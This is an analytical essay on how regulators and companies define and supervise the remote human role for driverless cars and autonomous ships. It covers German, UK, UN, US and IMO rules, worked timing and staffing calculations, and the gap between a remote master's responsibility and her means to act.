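Legislators define the remote person's job quite differently, and Germany has the most detailed rules. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a parked lorry, it must first put itself in a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse those that would endanger people.

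Two features of this procedure would have been useful in Austin. The supervisor approves an action and so knows what a "yes" will cause, and the law requires bad instructions to be refused, so this safeguard doesn't depend on a company's assurance. However, under German law the duty to refuse applies only when people would be in danger, so a car that detects nobody in the road might still pass a bus.

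Germany regulates remote driving separately. An ordinance has allowed it since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period, and treats the person at the remote control station as the driver.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, distinguishes journeys by whether anyone on board must be ready to drive. A user-in-charge sits within reach of the controls. This person is not liable for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when it issues a proper request, and becomes responsible again after that. On a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. The operator is normally a company, so the public can hold it responsible without the act treating an employee who responds to a vehicle's request for help as the driver. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of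 2027, with permits for earlier passenger services.

Countries agree on technical rules at the United Nations and can then apply them to the vehicles they approve. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. The system normally has to give that person at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it starts an emergency stop. The regulation has no role for a remote assistant because the person in the driver's seat is the fallback. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on audits of the manufacturer's safety management and evidence that the system is safe. If approved then, it would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest on the forum's usual timetable.

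The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards, as it is doing with the Cybercab. Abraham (2026), in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to update standards that assume a human driver, and that the old standards apply until it finishes. NHTSA can also investigate defects, attach conditions to exemptions and order companies to report crashes. Zoox, whose robotaxi has an exemption, told Senator Markey that the terms expressly permit remote guidance and require training and reporting. In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, delay and reporting.

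States decide who may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test driverless cars to keep a communication link with each car and to train their remote operators. Zoox cites this training rule in its letter, and Nuro says the department reviews Nuro's California-based assistants before adding them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, state law has also let the police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. The department proposed a wider revision of its rules in April 2025.

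US rules leave much more to the company than German rules do, including deciding when a car must reject advice. After an incident like the one in Austin, an American investigator has to work out what the company's own procedure was before asking whether anyone followed it.

### A safety layer or a missing ability

Markey's office argues that cars which often need human help are less autonomous than their makers claim. It also argues that companies in effect admit their cars depend on remote helpers when they design them to pull over after losing their connection.

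Aurora gives the clearest answer by requiring that a truck remain safe if nobody responds to its request "for whatever reason", for example by leaving the motorway and stopping. People help the truck to keep going, and pulling over is evidence that it can stay safe without them. That answers Markey's point about lost connections fairly well, so long as the truck can always find somewhere safe to stop. Motional's *Smart Choices* acknowledges that early robotaxis will meet situations they have not been trained for.

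Waymo calls remote assistance "a helpful safety redundancy" but also maintains that its cars drive safely without it. Both claims can be true if the assistance adds a little safety to a car that is already safe enough. But if a remote agent's correct answers can make a car safer, wrong answers can make it more dangerous, and Waymo can't consistently claim the benefit while ruling out the risk.

Missy Cummings's call for federal rules after the San Francisco power cut implies that fleets must always have remote staff. Waiting cars blocked streets that day, which supports her view. Experts quoted by WIRED, in a passage that Pixel Envy reproduces, say companies will need remote help as a backstop indefinitely because cars will always meet new situations. If they are right, requests for help may fall but the job will remain, and regulators should treat it as permanent.

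In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long written about automated-vehicle safety, argues that somebody who supplies a single input can count as a driver, even if they have no accelerator. He suggests that when a Waymo car requests help, it might be said to drop to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds, then return to Level 4.

This describes the moment in Austin better than "advice" does. The car stood still until a person answered, and the answer determined whether it moved. But a Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and can brake at once, whereas an agent who has clicked "No" may already be looking at another car's problem. Calling the agent a driver would probably turn a call-centre worker into another moral crumple zone.

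Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, defends Waymo's agents by likening them to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end and its agents do not follow a car that way. The same objection applies to the comparison with controllers. An agent who sees a scene for a few seconds knows much less about it than a controller knows about the traffic in their sector, and is less likely to notice that the last instruction was a mistake.

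### What outsiders still cannot check

The public can't judge these arguments without figures that the companies withhold, such as how often their cars request help. Publishing those rates alone could do harm. If newspapers ranked companies by them, engineers would be under pressure to reduce requests, but a car that doesn't request help with a school bus isn't necessarily safer than one that does. May Mobility is right that the companies' counts aren't currently comparable, which is a reason for a regulator to define a standard measure. It could be, for example, the number of answers per thousand miles that an agent gave and the car used, with separate figures for questions about traffic law.

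Agents' error rates would be more valuable. Companies could measure them with little effort, because an agent at a screen can't easily tell a recorded scene from a live one. Waymo already trains its staff with recordings of real events. If it slipped 3,000 recorded scenes with known answers into the ordinary queue and agents made no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the error rate on such scenes was below one in a thousand. At the rates its staffing would allow, this would take a tiny part of one week's work. It would be harder to include enough rare scenes, such as a bus with the sun behind it.

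Markey's office compares average delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and notes that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. A more useful measure would be the age of the image behind an agent's answer when the car acts on that answer. If the agent looks at a parked bus and takes eight seconds to reply, the bus may have put its stop arm out by then, and cutting 100 milliseconds from the transmission would make no difference. The car has to check again before it moves, which again raises the question of when it should overrule a person. A company could publish its rule for overruling agents without revealing any code. It could also report how often its cars reject advice and the results of tests with deliberately bad answers.

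Reporting rules based on crashes would miss the Austin case because there was no crash. It came to light because the bus had cameras and the school district reported what they recorded. Markey had asked every company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo, writing five weeks after its car passed the bus, declined to answer publicly, citing competitive harm and national security. The NTSB restricts what companies may publish about its open investigations, so Waymo may not have been free to discuss the Austin incident. But two weeks later the NTSB itself published the question, the answer and the agent's location, and these details do not appear to reveal any trade secret.

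## Supervising autonomous and remotely operated ships

A ship's supervisor on shore usually has more time to act than a robotaxi's remote agent, but is responsible for much more. The agent may spend ten seconds on one question and have no further contact with that car, while a master ashore is responsible for the whole ship, including any rescue it has to attempt, until another master takes over. The rules are unusually detailed for such a new job, because the International Maritime Organization adopted its code for autonomous ships when few were in service.

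### The centre and its link to the ship

A remote operations centre contains one or more control stations with screens, controls and communication equipment. The ship sends its position, radar picture, camera images, engine readings and alerts. The operator sends back a route, or a heading and speed if she is steering the ship directly. Close to land, the connection can use mobile networks, but in mid-ocean it depends on satellites.

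Under the code, a single failure should not reduce this link's capacity, and the ship should enter a fallback state, if necessary, when the connection deteriorates. The company should also decide in advance which data take priority when capacity falls.

The choice of which data to send over a slow link affects how well anyone can oversee the ship. Suppose a ship has eight cameras that each need 3 megabits a second, or 24 altogether. A list of 200 nearby vessels, at 100 bytes each every two seconds, needs only 0.08. If the link falls to 1 megabit a second, it makes sense to keep the list and drop most of the video. But the list contains only the vessels that the software has recognised, so the operator loses pictures in which she might have spotted a small wooden boat that the software missed, while her display still looks complete. A designer could reduce this problem by reserving enough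 capacity for one low-quality picture from whichever camera the operator chooses.

A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, must accept the performance of the link. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one.

### Allocating functions to people and software

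Under the code, the company describes each of a ship's modes of operation in a document called the concept of operations. For each mode, it records which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agent (a person or a piece of software) performs them, who supervises that agent and where everyone is. The allocation may change during a voyage, for example when the ship leaves harbour. The code does not assign a whole ship to one of the four degrees of autonomy that the organisation used in its earlier scoping exercise.

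The table shows one possible allocation for navigating a crewless coastal ship. The functions and the last column follow the code, and the rest is an example.

| Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it | What the code calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage planning | Software drafts the plan | Master ashore | The master approves the plan and any change to it |
| Situational awareness | Software on board | Remote operator | Continuous monitoring, with the results accessible to people |
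| Avoiding collisions and groundings | Software on board | Remote operator | Timely action that does not create another intolerable risk |
| Following the route | Software on board | Remote operator | Deviations within set limits, and an alert to the master if the ship must depart from the plan |

How far the ship may deviate from its route largely determines the operator's role. If the software may move the ship up to a mile to either side, it can turn to avoid a ferry without approval, and the operator is on the loop. If the limit is 200 metres, many turns to avoid other vessels will arguably be changes of plan that need the master's approval, and a slow answer leaves the ship on a collision course. The tighter limit may therefore be more dangerous in traffic, even though it looks more cautious.

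Under the code, software should also give the people supervising it accurate and unambiguous information, let them check a task's progress at any time, and confirm that their commands have taken effect. They should be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". The override for the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system.

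An independent override is hard to achieve from shore because the override command normally travels over the same link as all other communications. If the ship's antennas fail, the master still has authority over the ship but can't use it. Under the code, the master should be able to intervene in every mode of operation, and an override button ashore isn't enough to ensure this. The company also needs a second communication link to the ship or a fallback state that works without human help, and preferably both.

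### One master at a time

On a conventional ship, the master lives on board and holds command day and night. Under the code, a master may work ashore, and several masters may take turns during a voyage as long as only one is responsible at a time. A company can therefore run its centre in shifts. With eight-hour shifts, a ten-day voyage would involve 29 transfers of command.

At each transfer, the incoming master should be fully familiar with the ship and have enough time to establish situational awareness. Masters of conventional ships usually hand over after weeks or months, and can walk round the ship together. Masters ashore will have to hand over in minutes, from a screen, and one of the 29 briefings could easily omit a small fault. However, a master who goes home after eight hours should be less tired than one who has been on the bridge all night in fog.

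Under the current non-binding rule, the master should be on board whenever crew or other people are. This is sensible for a crew, because whoever decides whether to abandon ship should be able to see the danger firsthand. But a pilot who boards for an hour and a visiting technician are also people on board. Read literally, the rule would require the master to join a crewless ship for each such visit, and it would be impossible to follow when the ship picked up survivors at sea. Flag states will presumably interpret it more narrowly, but a binding version should specify whom it covers.

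Each ship may have only one master, but the rule does not prevent that person from commanding several ships. Masters should also receive alerts at all times, so the master of six ships would receive alerts from all six. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee that adopted the code in May 2026 saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. Companies will have to decide for themselves how to delegate these tasks and persuade each flag state that the arrangement is safe.

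Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires. A flag state may count remote experience as sea service when an officer renews a certificate, so the officer could remain qualified for years without standing on a bridge. This would help centres keep experienced staff, but it would also weaken the practical skills that make former ship's officers useful there, such as judging how a loaded ship will behave in a heavy swell.

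Remote operators may keep a watch from a centre ashore or share it with people on board, provided that everyone knows who has authority. A flag state may treat the centre as an extension of the bridge and so apply the ordinary watchkeeping rules there. One view in the committee was that this provision should wait for more operational experience, but the working group kept it. These rules are a reasonable starting point for rest hours and qualifications. They are less suitable for the lookout, because an officer on a bridge can see and hear the surroundings directly, whereas an operator ashore depends on the ship's sensors.

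### Always prepared to take over

Paragraph 8.7.2 is the most demanding provision on oversight. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people responsible should be ready at any moment to take over any of the software's tasks without endangering the operation.

Nobody can meet this literally, because every takeover carries some risk and no operator is always prepared. It makes more sense as a warning to designers not to give software a job that no operator could take back, for instance by letting a ship enter a narrow channel so fast that only the software can steer it through.

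The expectation that operators will stay attentive throughout a watch, which typically lasts four hours at sea, conflicts with the evidence that attention fades. An operator in a control centre has more to look at than the dial in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, but she will often watch a ship that follows its route correctly for days. As the software improves, she also gets less practice at correcting it.

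A good alert system reduces the operator's need to watch. Under the code, each situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable, and the alert should explain enough of the consequences for the operator to choose an action. Only the station in charge of the task should handle the alert. The ship should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state, when it can't reach one, and when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain. Urgent alerts should be few, to limit the cry-wolf effect.

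Alerts don't help with problems that the software fails to detect. Suppose a ship needs human help 200 times a year and raises an alert in 190 of those cases. If the operator resolves 95% of the cases with an alert but notices and resolves only half of the other ten, she fails in about 9.5 cases with an alert and 5 without one. The cases without an alert are 5% of the total but account for about a third of the failures.

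For the risk assessment, the code recommends mainly independent layers of protection. An operator who acts only when the software raises an alert is not an independent layer, because a sensor failure that misleads the software can also leave her uninformed. To count her as one, a company would have to give her information that doesn't pass through the navigation software, and a reason to look at it. The code says watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive but does not specify how. One way would be to have the operator compare a camera picture with the software's list of vessels every 15 minutes. This would probably work better than telling her to stay alert, at least until she began doing it without thinking.

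### Can a function be fully autonomous?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether any function can be completely autonomous under the Code. Working from an advanced draft, she points out that an autonomous system determines its actions without human intervention, while the oversight provisions require people who can intervene. She sees this as a contradiction, which the drafters acknowledged in paragraph 8.7.2 but did not resolve. She thinks the requirement for a minimum safe level of manning adds to the doubt.

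The definition and the oversight provisions conflict less than they appear to, because the definition concerns what happens when the system works as intended, while the provisions concern what people must be able to do if it doesn't. For example, a collision-avoidance program can choose and carry out a turn without anyone's intervention while an operator keeps the ability to stop it. The argument about manning is also weaker against the adopted text, which allows remote operators to fill the required positions, so a crewless ship can comply.

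Her doubt is stronger as an economic argument. If an operator must always be ready to take over each function, the company may save less labour than it hoped, even though the functions are autonomous by definition. It will then want to assign the operator more ships.

Friedman also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could work without people. The adopted text suggests that software ashore may perform functions, since an agent can be a person or a program, on board or remote. But a "remote operator" is by definition a qualified person, and every ship needs a human master. An unstaffed centre could therefore do some of the work, but a person would still have to be responsible.

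One of her legal points supports keeping people involved. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something humans cause, so pollution by a ship acting without human intervention might fall outside the definition. Keeping a human role would avoid this problem. The risk is probably small, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and somebody still decided to send the ship to sea.

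### A budget of 4.8 minutes

The time an operator has to act depends on the encounter. Suppose two cargo ships are approaching head-on, a crewless one at 12 knots and another at 13. When they are 2 nautical miles apart, the crewless ship's software cannot determine what to do and alerts an operator ashore. The ships are closing at 25 knots, so they will collide in 4.8 minutes (2 ÷ 25 × 60) if neither changes course or speed. The collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard, but in this example the other ship holds its course.

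It is easiest to work backwards from the manoeuvre. Suppose the operator turns 60° to starboard and wants to pass half a nautical mile clear. After the turn, the ships approach each other at 21.7 knots, of which 10.4 knots is sideways movement, so:

Passing distance = (10.4 ÷ 21.7) × distance when the turn takes effect = 0.48 × distance when the turn takes effect

To pass at 0.5 miles, she needs the turn to take effect while the ships are still 1.04 miles apart, 150 seconds before they would collide. If the swing takes a minute, she loses roughly 30 seconds compared with an instant turn, so she has to give the order with 180 seconds left. That leaves 108 seconds for everything before the order.

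| Step | What has to happen | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The alert reaches the centre, and the operator notices it and opens the ship's display | 18 | 270 |
| Orientation | She finds the other ship, looks for traffic and shallow water to starboard, and checks which mode her own ship is in | 60 | 210 |
| Decision | She chooses the turn, takes control and sends the order | 30 | 180 |
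| Manoeuvre | The ship swings and moves clear | 180 | 0 |

The time for the manoeuvre follows from the geometry and the assumed swing. The other three figures are one way to divide the 108 seconds, and a real operator may need longer to orient herself if she was watching another ship when the alert sounded. Each extra 10 seconds reduces the passing distance by about 60 metres. If orientation takes two minutes instead of one, the ships pass about 550 metres apart, which is uncomfortably close but not a collision.

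A gentler turn of 30° would leave no time for delay, because the ship would pass half a mile clear only if the turn took effect immediately, at the full 2 miles. An operator who has lost time must therefore turn more sharply, and she first needs to know that the water to starboard is clear.

Transmission delay matters little here, because the ship travels only about 6 metres in one second. A broken link or an operator away from her desk is far more serious. The distance at which the software alerts the operator matters most. An alert at 3 miles instead of 2 would add 144 seconds, giving her 252 seconds before she had to send the order, more than double the original time. It would also mean more alerts about ships that would have passed safely anyway, particularly in a busy strait.

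What counts as "ample time" under the code differs between a tanker and a harbour ferry, but a flag state could ask each company to calculate a time budget for every phase of the voyage, then test whether operators can keep to it. Showing a 99% success rate would take about 300 staged takeovers, which would be expensive but feasible in a simulator.

### Several ships under one centre

A centre that operates several ships should have a safe manning document for each and a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan. A company that adds a second ship to a centre approved for one may have to review the assumptions behind that approval. The code does not specify how many ships one operator may supervise.

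Average workload can make supervising ships look very easy. If each ship needs five minutes of an operator's attention once every 12 hours, the fan-out estimate is that one operator could supervise 145 ships. An operator with only six ships would be busy for about an hour a day.

Yet even with six ships, more than one would sometimes need her at the same time. Whenever one ship requests help, there is about a 3.4% chance that at least one of the other five is already receiving it. The six ships make 12 requests a day, so two would overlap about once every two and a half days. The later one would wait two and a half minutes on average, which is longer than the 108 seconds available in the head-on encounter. Most requests will be much less urgent, but the company can't control which ones overlap.

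This calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. A storm, a satellite failure or interference with satellite navigation could affect all six ships at once, as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's taxis. Under the code, an abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm, and an operator should be able to pass the alerts of selected ships to another station. In an emergency, dedicated operators and the master should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. These arrangements require other qualified people in the building, ready to act. The number of staff needed therefore depends almost entirely on the worst hour the company is prepared for, rather than on the average workload.

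### What trials have shown so far

MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed a crewless bulk carrier for ocean voyages and a shore control centre in which one operator would monitor six ships. In *From Desk to Field* (2015), Yemao Man, Monica Lundh and colleagues observed and interviewed participants who worked through scenarios with prototypes of the centre's displays. They used Endsley's levels of situation awareness to look for what was missing when the work moved from the bridge to the shore. Someone on the bridge can feel the ship roll and hear the engine change pitch, but an operator ashore gets this information only if the system is designed to send it. Interviews and observation are good for finding such gaps, but they can't establish how often the gaps would lead to an accident or whether one operator can safely monitor six ships.

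The best-known Japanese trials belong to MEGURI 2040, a programme to develop autonomous ships. In early 2022, the container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres on a return voyage from Tokyo Bay, through some of the busiest waters in the world. It navigated autonomously for about 99% of the 40 hours, with a crew on board who could step in. The remaining 1% amounts to 24 minutes, and how those minutes were distributed matters a great deal for supervision. A single planned takeover before berthing would be easy to staff from shore, while twelve unexpected takeovers of two minutes each would be much harder.

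The programme's later stage is more relevant to remote supervision. According to the IMO committee's report, Japan conducted its trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Such an arrangement can test how centres share staff and transfer control, including when one fails.

The Norwegian electric container ship Yara Birkeland began carrying fertiliser along a short coastal route in 2022. It sailed with a crew, which its owner planned to remove gradually as the technology proved reliable. Regular service gives engineers far more data than a demonstration voyage. But trips with an officer on board are weak evidence about supervision from shore, because the officer can correct a problem before anyone ashore has to notice it.

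Many seafarers have doubted that autonomous and remotely operated ships would be safe. In a 2018 survey by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, about 85% of respondents regarded crewless, remotely controlled ships as a threat to safety at sea. Their jobs were at stake, which is a reason for caution about the figure, but they also know what officers notice that sensors do not record. The code partly addresses their concern by keeping a human master and requiring operators ashore to hold seafarers' qualifications.

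### Responsibility without the means to act

A master can have full responsibility for a ship and still be unable to prevent an accident. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz, a postdoctoral fellow in law at Dalhousie University, calls this a capability gap. It arises when somebody is responsible for a ship's operation but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil that role. He distinguishes it from a gap in legal liability, which the MASS Code does not address.

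His argument is convincing, and it matters because a master may have too little time to act. If the software alerts her 60 seconds before a collision, she can't make the ship move half a mile in that time, even with a clear display, undisputed authority and a working override. An investigator who looked only at her position in the organisation would still find that she was in charge.

Da Luz therefore adds that somebody must be able to establish afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible, a requirement that accounts of effective oversight often omit. The code calls for records detailed enough to fully reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Such records could protect a master ashore from becoming a moral crumple zone. The minimum storage period of 30 days may be too short, though, because the records of a near miss could already be gone if another ship reports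 it six weeks later.

He also connects the master's capabilities to the flag state's duties. Under the law of the sea, a state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships, and each ship must have a qualified master. Moving the master ashore is compatible with this duty only if the control remains effective. A flag state that approved a centre without testing it under pressure would formally have a qualified master but little assurance of effective control.

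Rescue at sea is probably the hardest case for a master ashore. Masters have to help people in distress when they reasonably can. The code keeps this duty and calls for a plan specific to each ship, rescue equipment that works safely without a crew, and accommodation for survivors. Survivors should also be able to communicate with the centre.

Suppose a crewless ship finds people in cold water. The master can bring the ship close, shelter them from the waves and lower a ladder or a net. But exhausted people often can't climb, and there is nobody on board to help them up or treat them for hypothermia afterwards. Equipment that lifts people automatically might solve part of this, if it works in the sea conditions in which ships sink. Otherwise, the master may help most by reporting the position, staying nearby and calling another ship. Da Luz is right that formally appointing a master doesn't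 satisfy the duty to rescue if the designers didn't make rescue possible.

### The road to a binding code

The present code is a trial version. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on a mandatory code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the committee in May that 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

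Before then, an "experience-building phase" is supposed to show how the voluntary code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise this phase, so the task passed to the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, there is no framework and no outcome to assess.

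If the committee agrees on a framework this month, shipping companies will have little more than a year to gather experience before drafting begins. Accident counts will be almost useless over that period. If ten ships sailed for a year without a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per ship per year at 95% confidence, far higher than anyone would accept for conventional ships. Da Luz sensibly proposes looking at near misses and failed interventions, and testing difficult cases such as competing alerts from several ships, a deteriorating link or an override under time pressure.

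Some of the questions most relevant to operators are still open. Saudi Arabia proposed covering human-automation interaction in the code, but in May the committee postponed the proposal to the experience-building phase. Detailed guidance on training remote crews is due during the same phase, with mandatory standards to follow later. The committee noted a view that the code does not deal sufficiently with connectivity and needs an analysis of network capacity. There is no agreed limit on the number of ships per operator, or method for setting one.

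National authorities have to approve operations in the meantime. National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that the US Coast Guard issued guidance on 1 June 2026 for officers who evaluate unmanned, autonomous and remotely controlled operations. If countries collect different data, their experience will be hard to combine.

The December session is due to develop a common reporting template, which could prevent this. Companies should at least have to report the time from each alert to the operator's first effective action, the time she had available, and the number of ships she was supervising. With those figures from enough encounters, the drafters of the mandatory code could replace "ample time" with a requirement that a flag state can test.
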